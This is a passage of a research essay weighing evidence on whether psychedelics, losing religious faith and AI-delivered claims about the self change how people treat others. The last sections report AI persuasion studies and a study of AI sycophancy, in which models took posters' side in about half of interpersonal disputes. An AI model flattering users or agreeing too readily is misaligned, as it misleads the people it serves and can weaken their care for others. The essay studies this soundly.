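If psychedelics do make some people kinder, one possible explanation is that those people lose the sense of a separate self, conclude that everything is one, and treat others better as a result. There is evidence against each of these steps. Such a change would be the one Śāntideva and Parfit hoped for, and it would include the feeling that seems to have been missing among the Tibetan monastics.

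A person can feel at one with the universe during a psychedelic experience and still be a materialist afterwards. In Nayak and colleagues' survey, people who had more intense mystical experiences were no more likely to change their metaphysical beliefs.

The experience might instead affect conduct without changing beliefs. In the London trial, people who had felt more oceanic boundlessness reported a greater increase in concern for others (a correlation of 0.45 after a week and 0.28 after 12 weeks). Anxious ego dissolution did not predict this increase, and its correlations were slightly negative. This suggests that any effect came from the pleasant feeling of unity rather than the loss of self as such. *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin* does report a link with ego dissolution. Among meditators who took psilocybin or a placebo on a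 retreat, those who had lost their sense of boundaries most reported the largest changes in their attitudes and behavior four months later. In both studies, the same people rated their experience and its effects, so a tendency to describe everything positively would produce the same correlation.

Drugs can also make people more generous without dissolving the self. In a placebo-controlled experiment with 20 men, Gabay and colleagues found that MDMA (ecstasy) substantially increased how much the men offered other players ($d$ = 0.82). MDMA makes people feel warm toward one another but doesn't usually cause ego dissolution, so warmth is probably enough to increase generosity temporarily.

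Almost no research has tested whether these changes in belief affect conduct. Timmermann and colleagues found that people whose beliefs shifted further from physicalism also felt better, but did not measure how they treated others. Rucker and colleagues did test this, but did not measure metaphysical beliefs. Psychedelics seem to shift belief about as far as arguments against free will do, so detecting an effect on conduct through belief could again take thousands of people in each group, and the largest of these drug trials had 89 in total.

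Research on the fear of death provides slightly more direct evidence. *Embracing change* compared long-term ayahuasca users with people who had never used it and found that the users' greater acceptance of impermanence, not their beliefs about what exists, accounted for the difference in how the two groups dealt with death. The comparison can't establish a cause because long-term users choose to keep taking ayahuasca, but it suggests that a change in attitude may matter more than a change in metaphysical belief.

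Dropout can also create an apparent change in belief or kindness. Suppose one person in ten shifts by a full standard deviation after taking a psychedelic and nobody else changes. The true average shift is 0.1. If the people who changed are five times as likely to answer the last questionnaire, they will make up about 36 percent of those who do, and the average shift will appear to be

$$\frac{0.1 \times 5}{0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.36$$

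standard deviations. Timmermann and colleagues' main comparisons used 122 of 866 respondents, so a bias of this size is quite possible.

A placebo is less useful in psychedelic trials than in most drug trials because participants can tell from the effects whether they have taken the drug. Kerr-Gaffney and colleagues acknowledge that their participants very likely knew what they had taken, and that those with high hopes for psilocybin may have reported changes for that reason. More than a third had used it before. Participants on 10 mg reported about as much overall change in values as those on 25 mg. The lower dose may already be enough, or participants may mostly have been reporting what they thought a psychedelic does. A better comparison would use another drug with obvious effects, so that both groups had reason to think they had received psilocybin.

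### Consent to a possible change of worldview

Doctors have to tell patients about important risks, and some ethicists think a changed worldview is one of them. A man who takes psilocybin for depression and comes to believe in a spirit world may feel better but become estranged from his wife or his church. Nayak and colleagues mention the more sinister possibility that political or religious groups could use psychedelic therapy to convert people.

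How much to tell patients about possible changes in belief depends partly on how often they happen. Timmermann and colleagues think their results may oblige clinics and researchers to mention the possibility when they ask for consent. Nayak and colleagues think fears of conversion may be exaggerated, but they still want patients to know about the possibility and warn against using their results to weaken safeguards. Their caution seems right, because individual beliefs can change even when the average doesn't. If 5 percent of patients lost their faith and another 5 percent found one, the share of believers would stay the same, but one patient in ten would have had a change in belief that most people would want to know about in advance.

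Some people find the change distressing. Psychedelic researchers use the term "ontological shock" for an experience that overturns a person's picture of reality. *Navigating groundlessness*, an interview study of people who struggled with such an experience, describes the existential distress that can follow. Like the interviews with troubled meditators, it can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that values can become unstable in this way, which a survey of average beliefs would miss.

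Scholars also disagree about what a therapist should do after the experience. Sjöstedt-Hughes proposes offering patients an optional discussion of metaphysics. A patient who felt her mind had merged with nature might be less inclined to dismiss the experience as a delusion if she learned that Spinoza had defended a similar view. He also expects the discussion to make the treatment more meaningful, since the experiences that seem to help patients most are often metaphysical.

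In *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, a commentary on his proposal, Cheung and Yaden (2024) prefer to let patients raise metaphysics themselves. They worry that a menu of worldviews could push patients to choose one, or amplify a change in belief that would otherwise have been small. They cite the philosopher Chris Letheby, who argues that new metaphysical beliefs are a side effect of psychedelic therapy and not the reason it works. They also cite the World Psychiatric Association's position that psychiatrists should not use their role to promote "spiritual or secular worldviews".

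Cheung and Yaden have the stronger case if psychedelics make people more open to influence, because patients may then be unusually ready to accept their therapist's preferred philosophy. But a therapist who says nothing isn't neutral either if the therapy room has a statue of the Buddha. The consent form raises a similar difficulty, because telling patients that psilocybin may change their view of reality creates an expectation that may help bring the change about. Researchers could test this by giving one group of patients a standard warning and another a more detailed one, then asking both about their beliefs some months later.

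## Leaving a religion

It seems rare for people to lose their faith after a dose of psilocybin, but many lose it over several years without any drug. According to *Religious residue* (2021), a set of studies by Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues, more than a billion people have no religious affiliation, and some of them used to have one. Psychologists call giving up a religious belief, identity or membership *deconversion*. It can be an ontological crisis for someone whose values refer to God, and it often changes a person's view of reality far more than reading a page of Crick does. But researchers can't choose who deconverts, and people who leave a religion usually lose several things at once.

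### Belief, identity and community

*Disbelief, Disengagement, Discontinuance, and Disaffiliation* (Van Tongeren and DeWall, 2023) divides leaving a religion into the four parts in its title. A person can stop accepting the doctrines, lose the emotional bond, drop the practices, or leave the community. People often do some of these without the others. A woman who no longer believes in God may keep singing in the choir because her friends are there, and a man who is furious with his bishop may stop going to Mass but still pray every night. *Leaving the Catholic Church* notes that few studies have followed people long enough to see which happens first.

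Someone who leaves a religion may lose a belief, an identity and a community, and each loss could affect conduct differently. Someone who stops believing in God no longer expects God to see what he does. If he also stops thinking of himself as a Catholic, he may care less about what Catholics are supposed to do. And if he leaves the parish, nobody there asks him to donate or to help at the food bank.

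Questionnaires often don't separate losing faith from leaving a religious community. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* used a scale with a section for each, but added all the scale's sections together to measure the intensity of deconversion. A teenager who doubts that God exists can therefore get the same score as one who believes but finds church dull. Another section measures whether teenagers find religious moral principles impractical, so the total would partly reflect moral attitudes even if losing faith didn't affect those attitudes.

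Other studies ask people whether they are religious now and whether they used to be, which measures identity but doesn't show that they have stopped believing. In *To Hell With the Devil*, a preregistered study of 925 people, those who had left religion still held some of its negative beliefs. A man who no longer calls himself a Christian may still be a little afraid of hell, and if that fear kept him honest before, it may still do so.

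### What people keep

Religious residue is the persistence of religious values and habits in people who have left religion. Van Tongeren and colleagues looked for it by comparing people who were currently, formerly and never religious. Their first study included 3,071 people, and a preregistered second study of 1,626 added a measure of charitable giving. Across the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, formerly religious people differed from both other groups.

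A third study used data from 31,604 New Zealanders, including whether they volunteered over time. The British Psychological Society's Research Digest reports that volunteers who lost their religion were more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. A better test of whether leaving religion reduces volunteering would compare them with volunteers who stayed religious. For example, if 60 percent of those who left were still volunteering a few years later, compared with 80 percent of those who stayed, leaving might have caused one in five of the leavers to stop, even though most continued.

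The Digest also points out that many nonreligious people volunteer. Volunteering may become part of anyone's identity, so a former Methodist may keep visiting the hospital for the same reason as her atheist colleague, not because of a lingering effect of her religion.

*Religious Identity and Morality* reports three further studies of "moral foundations", the broad concerns people draw on when judging right and wrong. The usual five are care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. In the first study, with 312 people, the currently religious endorsed the foundations most, former believers less, and the never religious least. The second, with 957 people, found the same pattern. The third, with 2,071, found evidence of a religious residue in former believers, but also of its decay.

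Some of the same researchers write in The Conversation that they expected some of religion's influence to remain after people leave, because religion shapes how people think, what they do every week and whom they know. These need not all change when someone stops identifying with a religion. A four-wave study of young Americans, *‘Residue effect’* (Gayman, 2021), also fits this account. It found that those who had left religion still held values very similar to those of people who had stayed.

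But former believers could score in the middle even if their former religion has no lasting effect on them. Suppose committed believers score 5 on a moral scale, people raised without religion score 3, and people from lukewarm religious families score 4. If only the lukewarm leave, former believers will score 4, midway between the other two groups, although leaving changed nobody's score. This makes it harder to explain why the difference fades with time since leaving, unless people who left long ago were already different from people who left recently.

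Moral foundations scores also measure moral judgment rather than behavior, and a lower score isn't always worse. For example, someone who scores lower on purity may only have stopped disapproving of gay people.

Religion seems to have less lasting influence on political views. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combined eight samples from three countries (11,017 people) and found that people who had left religion were more politically liberal than religious people. Two of its studies followed people over time, which makes it less likely that the difference exists only because liberals leave religion more often.

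### Following the same people

The table summarizes four panel studies that include people who left a religion.

| Study | Before leaving | Around the time of leaving | Afterwards | Conduct toward others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleidorn and colleagues, Netherlands | Belief and practice fell | Belief and practice fell further; agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness fell | Belief and practice kept falling | Not measured |
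| Stronge and colleagues, New Zealand | Agreeableness fell; "honesty-humility" rose | – | – | Not measured |
| Chen and Streib, Germany and the United States | Low religiosity, low extraversion, high openness, poorer relationships | Low religiosity | Greater enjoyment of thinking; low extraversion | Not measured |
| *Religious residue*, New Zealand | – | – | Most volunteers continued | Volunteering, as people reported it |

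Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion*, used 11 waves of surveys of about 20,000 Dutch adults, 450 of whom left Christianity. Their personalities changed little, and their well-being did not change. Belief and practice were already declining before people left, so a study that began when they stopped identifying as Christian would have missed part of the process.

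The 181 people who converted to Christianity also became slightly less agreeable around the time they converted, so the fall in agreeableness among people who left their religion may not mean that unbelief makes people behave worse. Any major change of identity may make people harder to get along with for a while, perhaps because they are arguing with their families about it. Or whatever prompted the change, such as a divorce, may also have put them in a worse mood.

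Stronge and colleagues (2021) followed 31,604 New Zealanders over nine years, some of whom converted or left a religion. According to a summary on Patheos, people who left had begun to change beforehand. Formally leaving therefore can't have caused the first changes, although an earlier loss of belief might have. The rise in "honesty-humility" doesn't necessarily mean that people lied less, because the survey measures this trait with questions about whether they feel entitled to more and would enjoy being seen in an expensive car (Bulbulia, *Who Benefits from Religious Attendance?*).

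Chen and Streib (2026), in *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*, drew on two decades of research with 4,451 people and followed 502 of them, with measurements about eight years before and eight years after deconversion. Low religiosity, doubts about the truth of their religion's texts and teachings, and poorer relationships with others all strongly predicted that people would leave. The link with poorer relationships makes it harder to learn how leaving affects conduct, because people with few friends at church have less reason to stay and may also have been asked for fewer favors before they left. Chen and Streib did measure generativity, a concern for guiding and providing for the next generation, but they did not single it out among the outcomes.

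Apart from the volunteering data, these panels provide almost no evidence about how people behaved. The closest other measure is agreeableness, which is based on people's own answers to questions such as whether they sympathize with others' feelings. Among the meditators in the ReSource Project, changes in self-described kindness were almost unrelated to changes in generosity.

Small average changes may again hide large individual ones. Hui and colleagues followed Chinese Protestants for three years. According to the Research Digest, about half of those who lost their faith became less depressed and anxious than people who kept it, and about half became more so. Nobody seems to have checked whether their treatment of other people also improved in some cases and worsened in others.

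### Scandals, Sunday shopping and rain

Natural experiments come closer to showing cause, because something outside people's control keeps them away from church. *Losing my religion* (Bottan and Perez-Truglia, 2015) compares the same places before and after news of sexual abuse scandals in the American Catholic Church, using 3,024 scandals that became public between 1980 and 2010. Most of the alleged abuse had happened decades earlier, so the date of the news had little to do with what was happening in the parish at the time. In the two years before the news, trends in church attendance and giving in these places were not noticeably different from those elsewhere.

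The table shows what had changed four or more years after a scandal. The survey results cover people raised as Catholics, and the other figures cover everyone in the area. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Attends church more than once a month | −12.2 points | −21 to −3 |
| Believes in God | +0.6 points | −13 to +14 |
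| Believes in an afterlife | +1.2 points | −8 to +10 |
| Charitable giving | −1.3% | −2.1 to −0.5 |
| Census forms returned | +0.2% | −0.2 to +0.6 |
| Voter turnout | −0.1% | −0.9 to +0.7 |

People stopped going to church but apparently kept believing. Bottan and Perez-Truglia say that the data rule out a fall in belief as large as the fall in attendance. This is right for belief in the afterlife, but the range for belief in God just includes a fall of that size.

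A fall of 1.3 percent in giving sounds trivial, but most people in these areas were not Catholic. Catholic households made about 23 percent of the donations, so if only they cut back, their giving fell by about 5.7 percent. Meanwhile, the number of Catholics fell by between 9 and 14 percent, depending on the measure. If the people who left did all the cutting back, and had previously given as much as the average Catholic, they reduced their giving by somewhere between

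$$\frac{5.7}{14} \approx 40\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{5.7}{9} \approx 63\%$$

which is a large change in behavior for people who mostly still believed in God.

Some of this money would have gone to the church itself, for expenses such as priests' salaries and building repairs, so giving less of it does not necessarily mean that people became less generous. Bottan and Perez-Truglia therefore looked at donations to Catholic charities that provide social services, such as homeless shelters. These donations fell by about 13 percent, though the estimate is imprecise. The number of people working in social services in the area fell by 3.6 percent, but the costs of the abuse cases may have contributed.

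The timing of the decline in giving counts against another possible explanation, that Catholics were angry and no longer trusted anything associated with the church. For about three years after a scandal, many of those who left Catholicism tried other denominations, and total giving did not detectably fall. It fell later, when most of them had ended up with no religion. Hungerman also found that the scandals benefited some other denominations. People evidently kept giving while they had a congregation, even if it was a different one.

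Klein Teeselink and Melios, in *Religion, Identity, and Preferences*, used the same scandals to study millions of first-year college students. A scandal reduced both Catholic identification and church attendance by about one percentage point. Students who gave up their Catholic identity became less likely to join sports teams, clubs and fraternities. They also became more supportive of abortion rights and same-sex marriage but less supportive of universal health care.

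Klein Teeselink and Melios estimate that these students moved nearly two points to the left on a five-point political scale. This is probably an overestimate. A scandal changed the identity of only about one student in a hundred, so a two-point move by those students would shift the average of all students by 0.02 points. If disgust with the bishops also moved students whose identity did not change, and this accounted for just 0.01 points of that shift, the true effect of leaving would be about half as large as estimated. The same problem affects every estimate of this kind, including those for giving.

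Evidence from the repeal of Sunday trading bans avoids the problem of disgust. Many American states once banned most shops from opening on Sundays, and they dropped these "blue laws" at different times and for varied reasons. In *The Church vs. the Mall*, Gruber and Hungerman (2006) found that church attendance and donations to churches fell after a repeal, but donations to other causes did not.

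They then looked at drinking and drug use in a survey that followed young Americans. Both increased after a repeal, but only among people who had been going to church. The gap in heavy drinking between religious and nonreligious people shrank by about half. Heavy drinking is a doubtful measure of moral behavior because it often hurts mainly the drinker, though it also breaks the rules of many churches. The new opening hours could also have affected churchgoers by giving some of them a Sunday job and more money to spend.

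Repealing the trading bans reduced voter turnout by about 3 percent, according to a study by Gerber and colleagues that Bottan and Perez-Truglia cite, but neither study of the scandals found any effect on turnout. Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest that shopping draws people away from civic life in general, while a scandal drives them away only from the church. If so, the effect of leaving a religion depends on why a person leaves.

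Sunday rain between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., when most American services take place, reduces church attendance by 17 percent, according to the University of Texas at San Antonio (2022). *Sinning in the Rain* (Moreno-Medina, 2023) compares years with more and fewer rainy Sunday mornings between 1980 and 2016. One more rainy Sunday morning raised the number of drug, alcohol and white-collar crimes that year, but not violent or property crimes. Rain does not change people's religious beliefs, so if lower attendance caused the increase, people can behave worse without any change in belief. However, it would be surprising if missing one sermon led anyone to commit fraud, and rain may disrupt other things that people do on Sundays.

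### Whether belief or participation matters

These events suggest that going to church affects conduct, especially giving, even when belief stays the same. Surveys that follow individuals support this. Aksoy and Wiertz (2024) compared each person's answers over time in two British panels, of about 26,000 and 80,000 people, and found that attending services more often made people more trusting of others. Bulbulia analyzed 46,377 New Zealanders over six years and found that attending more often slightly increased donations and neighborliness, while attending less often reduced cooperation by a larger amount. Studies of people who become religious may therefore underestimate what happens when people leave. But only 17 percent of the New Zealanders attended services at the start, and more than half of the sample did not answer the final survey, so the estimate for people who stopped going depends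 on a fairly small group and on statistical corrections for those who dropped out of the study.

One reason participation would matter for giving is that people give more when someone asks them. Bottan and Perez-Truglia describe an experiment in which being approached by Salvation Army collectors raised donations by 75 percent. In another, fundraisers left flyers on doors before visiting, and adding a box that people could tick to avoid the visit cut giving by 30 percent. A parishioner is asked to give every week. After leaving, he may be just as willing to help but rarely have to decide whether to give.

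Some evidence does favor belief. *Transactional effects between personality and religiosity* followed over 12,000 Dutch people through 11 annual surveys and examined belief in God, attendance and prayer separately. When people's belief in God grew stronger, they later described themselves as more agreeable, but changes in attendance or prayer had no such link. When people became more agreeable, their belief in God also later grew stronger.

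This conflicts with the research on giving, unless belief mainly affects how people see themselves and attendance mainly affects what they do. Nobody has tested that explanation. The Dutch researchers measured personality rather than donations, and the natural experiments have no group that stopped believing but kept going to church.

For the same reason, the scandals don't show that belief in God has no effect on conduct. Most of the people who stopped going to church seem to have gone on believing, like the people who read Crick and still believed in free will, so their behavior can't show what happens when belief disappears. A Catholic who stays home on Sunday may remain honest because she thinks God is watching, and her children, who grow up without that belief, may turn out differently. Bottan and Perez-Truglia note that religion in childhood may shape deep values more than anything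 that happens in adulthood.

### A randomized program

Economists have studied the opposite change by randomly assigning religious instruction. Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2021) worked with International Care Ministries, an evangelical charity in the Philippines that runs a 15-week program for very poor families. The full program combines lessons on Protestant values and theology with lessons on health and earning a living. The researchers randomly assigned communities, with more than 6,000 households in total, to receive the full program, the religious lessons alone, the practical lessons alone, or nothing. This allowed them to compare programs that differed only in their religious content, a comparison that most research on meditation and psychedelics lacks.

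Six months after the program ended, families who had received the religious lessons were more religious and had higher incomes than families who had not. They were not detectably better fed or more satisfied with their lives, and they rated their economic standing relative to other people lower. Thirty months after the program, they were no longer more religious, but more of them called themselves Protestant and fewer called themselves Catholic. This again suggests that parts of religion, such as identity and devotion, can change separately.

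The experiment shows that teaching can change religious commitment for at least half a year, whereas most texts against free will have had much less effect on readers' beliefs. It reveals less about moral behavior, since its main outcomes were economic. Even if the families had become more generous, the doctrine might not have been the cause, because the lessons also brought neighbors together every week to hear a pastor. Most Filipinos were already Christian, so few of the families could have gone from disbelief to belief. It would be hard to get ethical approval for the opposite experiment, in which researchers persuade randomly chosen believers to give up their faith.

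### Reminders of God

Psychologists have tried to separate the effect of belief from that of churchgoing by reminding people of God in experiments. Shariff and Norenzayan (2007) asked 50 people to rearrange jumbled words into sentences. For half of them, some of the sentences contained religious words such as "divine" and "sacred". Each person then received ten $1 coins and could leave as many as they liked for a stranger. Those who had seen the religious words left an average of $4.22, compared with $1.84 for the others.

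A second experiment, with 75 people, added a group that saw words about secular authority, such as "jury" and "police". People left $4.56 after the religious words, $4.44 after the secular ones and $2.56 after neutral ones. Shariff and Norenzayan thought religious words might make people feel watched by a supernatural agent. By the same reasoning, thoughts of the police could have an equally strong effect.

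The finding that hidden religious words increase giving has not replicated well. Gomes and McCullough (2015) ran a preregistered replication with several hundred people and found that the words made no difference to how much they gave. Billingsley, Gomes and McCullough (2018) ran two more tests online, and hidden religious words again had no effect, even on religious participants. Openly asking people to think about religion increased giving slightly, but only among religious participants.

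The evidence on cheating is similar. In a well-known 2008 experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, students who had recalled books they had read exaggerated how many puzzles they had solved, but students who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not. When 19 laboratories repeated this with 4,674 people, those who had tried to recall the commandments claimed to have solved about a tenth of a puzzle more than the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

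Pooling the experiments has not settled whether religious reminders improve behavior. Shariff, Willard and colleagues combined 93 experiments, 25 of which measured generosity, cheating or similar behavior, and concluded that the reminders improve conduct, though not reliably among people who aren't religious. Van Elk and colleagues (2015) then reanalyzed the data with two corrections for small-study bias. The effect disappeared under one, a regression like the one used on the free-will experiments, but remained under the other. They argued that only large preregistered replications could settle which result was right. Judging by the replications since then, subtle reminders probably have no effect, and open reminders seem to have a small effect on believers.

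Even a reliable effect in these experiments would be weak evidence about people who lose their faith. Suppose a woman gives $4 whenever she has the chance because she believes in God, and would give $2 if she didn't. She believes in God whether or not she has just read the word "sacred", so she gives $4 whichever group she is in, and the experiment finds no effect even though losing her faith would halve her giving. Now suppose a man gives $4 when something reminds him of God and $2 otherwise. The experiment finds a large effect, but if he is rarely reminded, losing his faith would hardly change what he gives over a year.

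The experiments also compare believers thinking about God with believers thinking about something else. People who left a religion long ago, like longtime doubters of free will, may have found other reasons to behave well. Shariff and Norenzayan's second experiment suggests that some of those reasons might come from institutions such as juries and the police, which remain part of people's lives after they stop believing in God.

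## When an AI tells people what they are

People who leave a religion often keep much of what it taught them, including values that referred to a God they no longer believe in. Engineers who design an artificial agent can't assume that it would keep its goals so easily if its beliefs changed in a similar way. Their attempts to work out what would happen to those goals have since given people a way to think about their own goals. This question may soon become practical because of AI-delivered self-knowledge, meaning claims a person learns from an AI system about their own nature, motives or mind. For example, an AI might tell a man that he has no lasting self, or that he gives to charity mainly to impress his sister.

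### Goals that refer to missing things

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers taught it classical physics, in which temperature depends on how atoms move. If it then learns quantum physics, its new picture of the world may not contain atoms as basic objects. Its goal no longer has a clear meaning, and it can't plan until it has translated the goal into the new terms. An agent's model of what exists is called its ontology, so De Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis.

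De Blanc proposed matching each state $s$ in the new model to the state it most resembles in the old one, then asking how good the old state was:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = U_{\text{old}}(\varphi(s))$$

Here $U$ is the agent's utility function, which scores how much it wants each state, and $\varphi$ is the translation. The translation can be uncertain. For example, a new state may count as either of two old states, each with probability 0.5. The best translation is the one that most closely matches the two models' predictions about what the agent will observe and what its actions will do.

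De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. The computer matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square evenly between the two old middle squares. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computing for large models. He also noted that people have ontological crises, and suggested finding out how they resolve them.

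Wei Dai (2012) took up that suggestion in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He imagined a robot that collects loose change around the house until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics. Its goal is defined in terms of coins, but its new model contains only particles, so it crashes. Dai thinks people's values similarly apply to a world made up of themselves, other people and inanimate matter, none of which is basic in physics. People who learn physics don't crash, because they keep the everyday model and consult the physics only when it is useful. He doubts that this will work forever, for example if people can one day copy or merge their minds. He also takes seriously the possibility that there is no principled way to translate people's values into the terms of physics, in which case some feelings of nihilism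 would be justified.

LessWrong's encyclopedia gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. Dai thinks it is a mild one at most, because removing God from a believer's world still leaves the self, other people and everything else to care about. That fits the evidence of religious residue, although a believer who derived every duty from God's commands would have to rethink more of their morality.

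### Selfishness without a self

Dai mentions selfishness as a value that may need translating. Suppose a woman weights her own welfare at 1 and a stranger's at 0.2. An AI then convinces her that there is no lasting self, only a series of mental states connected more or less strongly. Her selfish motive was about "me", including herself at 70, and nothing in her new view matches that "me" exactly. She could translate the motive in several ways.

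| What now counts as "me" | Weight on the woman at 70 | Weight on a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever has her body and memories | 1 | 0.2 |
| Whoever is connected to her, in proportion to the connection (here 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Nobody | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Everybody | 1 | 1 |
| No translation, so the motive stops working | None | 0.2 |

The 0.6 comes from giving the woman at 70 a 0.5 probability of being the same person, with a weight of 1, and a 0.5 probability of being a stranger, with a weight of 0.2 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2). This is roughly Parfit's view. Counting everybody as "me" is closer to what some people report after a psychedelic experience of unity, and it is the only translation that makes the woman care more about strangers. If nobody counts as "me", she becomes impartial only by caring less about her own future.

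The doctrine of no-self doesn't determine which translation she should use. By de Blanc's standard, the best one is probably the one that changes nothing, because both theories predict that tomorrow's dental appointment will hurt someone with her body and memories. But people don't run a computer search when they change their minds, so she may settle on whichever translation suits her mood, or the one the AI mentions next. If an AI told her she had no lasting self and then added that she needn't keep last year's promises, it would be supplying the translation along with the doctrine, and the translation might affect her conduct much more than the doctrine would.

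### Whether motives depend on theories

The online encyclopedia article *Rescuing the utility function*, from Arbital, argues that a new theory of what things are made of should not, by default, change what anyone values. Its main example is a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. According to the article, it is sensible to conclude that warmth is made of moving particles and keep valuing it, though some members might despair that the universe contains no real warmth. The article applies the same reasoning to moral responsibility and to happiness, arguing that happiness is no less worth having when we learn that it involves neurons.

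The article presents this as advice about how people should react, but it also makes a psychological claim that would make the advice easy to follow. It claims that people's emotions respond automatically to their everyday picture of the world and not to abstract theories, so someone who has decided that nothing matters still has the feelings she had before and can "snap out of it". This fits the Tibetan monastics, who denied the self but still feared its destruction, and the many people who read Crick and went on as before. If the claim is right, it counts against Parfit and Śāntideva as well as Smilansky, because a doctrine that can't affect people's motives can't improve them either.

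The argument works best for things that turn out to be made of something unexpected. As one commenter on Dai's post pointed out, learning that something isn't real is harder to cope with than learning that it isn't fundamental. For example, particles can fill the role of heat, but there is no obvious replacement for a God who answers prayers.

People can also take a while to recover. Another commenter described being depressed for about two weeks after giving up the idea that the universe has meaning, then concluding that caring about things is simply how humans are built, and enjoying life more than before. One anecdote from a philosophy forum is very weak evidence, but it shows why researchers would need to question people more than once. A survey in the first two weeks would have found a collapse of values and missed the later improvement.

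### Feedback about one's own character

No published experiment appears to have had an AI argue with people about free will, the self or God and then measured how those people treated others. The closest is a study that used a fake algorithm.

*No Differential Effects of Neural and Psychological Explanations of Psychopathy* (2018) reports an online experiment with 760 people from 47 countries. They read that people have little insight into their own characters, but that a computer could work out their "moral alarm" from what they had liked on Facebook. Moral alarm was described as the anxiety that people feel when they behave badly, which psychopaths lack. Everyone entered a link to their profile, but the researchers never analyzed it. Instead, a randomly chosen half of the participants were told that their moral alarm was about a fifth weaker than average and that this made them more likely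 to behave badly. The other half were told that theirs was about a fifth stronger. Some read that the alarm was in their brain and others that it was in their mind.

Participants then rolled a virtual die that always came up two, then six, then three. Their first roll set the value of a lottery prize, at £10 a point, and they reported it themselves. Those who had been told their moral alarm was weak were no more likely to lie about the roll. They were also no more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in imaginary dilemmas, and it made no difference whether the feedback mentioned the brain or the mind. The cheating data were about ten times more likely if the feedback had no effect than under the researchers' alternative hypothesis.

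This is only partly reassuring. Only about 6 percent of participants cheated, and with about 380 people in each feedback group, the experiment could reliably detect a rise from 4 to 9 percent but not a much smaller one. About a third of the participants disbelieved the feedback or the explanation of moral alarm, though excluding them didn't change the results. It is also easy to dismiss a single verdict from a stranger's algorithm, whereas an AI that had read years of someone's messages could support its verdict by quoting examples.

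Seto and Hicks (2016), in *Disassociating the Agent From the Self*, made the material personal in a different way, by asking 297 Americans to choose a few statements about free will and describe experiences that showed the statements to be true or, in the other group, false. The two groups then differed in belief in free will by $d$ = 1.18, about four times the average for such experiments. Those who had written against free will felt more alienated from their "true selves" ($d$ = 0.25) and less aware of what their true selves were like ($d$ = 0.33).

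In a second experiment, 282 people did the same writing task and then made 24 choices between money for themselves and money for a charity. Those who had written against free will felt less strongly that their choices expressed their true selves ($d$ = 0.35). The difference in alienation was smaller this time and not significant ($d$ = 0.19). The published article doesn't report whether the two groups chose differently, so it shows a change in how people felt about their moral decisions, but not whether the decisions themselves changed.

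As in the forgiveness experiments, there was no neutral group, so writing in favor of free will may have caused part of the difference. Spending several minutes recalling times when other people pushed them around might also make people feel out of touch with themselves, whatever they believe about free will. Still, people who are less sure that their choices are their own may find it harder to be guided by their values, which would be a mild form of value instability. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to make the same choices again a month later and checking whether they had become less consistent.

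### How far an AI can change a belief

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand published experiments in which Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. The effect sizes were 0.79 and 1.15, compared with 0.29 for the usual attempts to weaken belief in free will.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed one feature of the conversations at a time to find out why they work. Their two experiments included 1,290 and 903 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their reasons for believing it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the AI. The AI remained about as persuasive when participants knew in advance that it would try to change their minds, when the conversation was presented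 as a debate, and when its answers were half as long. A single message written for the person could replace the conversation. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or arguments.

If AI changes people's minds mainly by giving them facts, it may have less success with metaphysical beliefs. It can tell someone who thinks the moon landings were fake exactly why the flag seemed to wave. No comparable fact settles whether people have free will, and philosophers who agree about how the brain works still disagree about free will. More of a person's thinking also usually depends on a belief in free will than on a theory about the moon. However, most people have never heard a good argument against free will from someone who could answer their objections, and an AI could give them that.

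Political opinions are a better comparison, since they also involve questions that facts don't settle. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. More than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later. So opinions changed by an AI can last, but not always as well as the conspiracy experiments suggest.

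All of these studies measured self-reported beliefs, so demand effects are possible. The effect of a text arguing against free will faded once people could no longer connect the later questionnaire with the text. It would be worth running the same test on conversations with an AI.

If an AI can change metaphysical beliefs as much as it changes conspiracy beliefs, researchers could test whether those beliefs affect conduct. Suppose it lowered belief in free will by 0.79 standard deviations and, as assumed earlier, each standard deviation of belief changes conduct by 0.2 standard deviations. The effect on conduct would be about 0.16 standard deviations. By the same formula as before, an experiment would need about 610 people in each group, a number researchers could easily recruit, compared with about 4,700 if participants read a text instead. Researchers would have to tell participants beforehand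 that they might leave with a different view of themselves, and a control group should spend the same amount of time talking to the AI about cats and dogs.

### Flattery and apologies

The best evidence that an AI can change how people treat each other comes from research on sycophancy, not metaphysics. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter people and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51 percent of cases on average.

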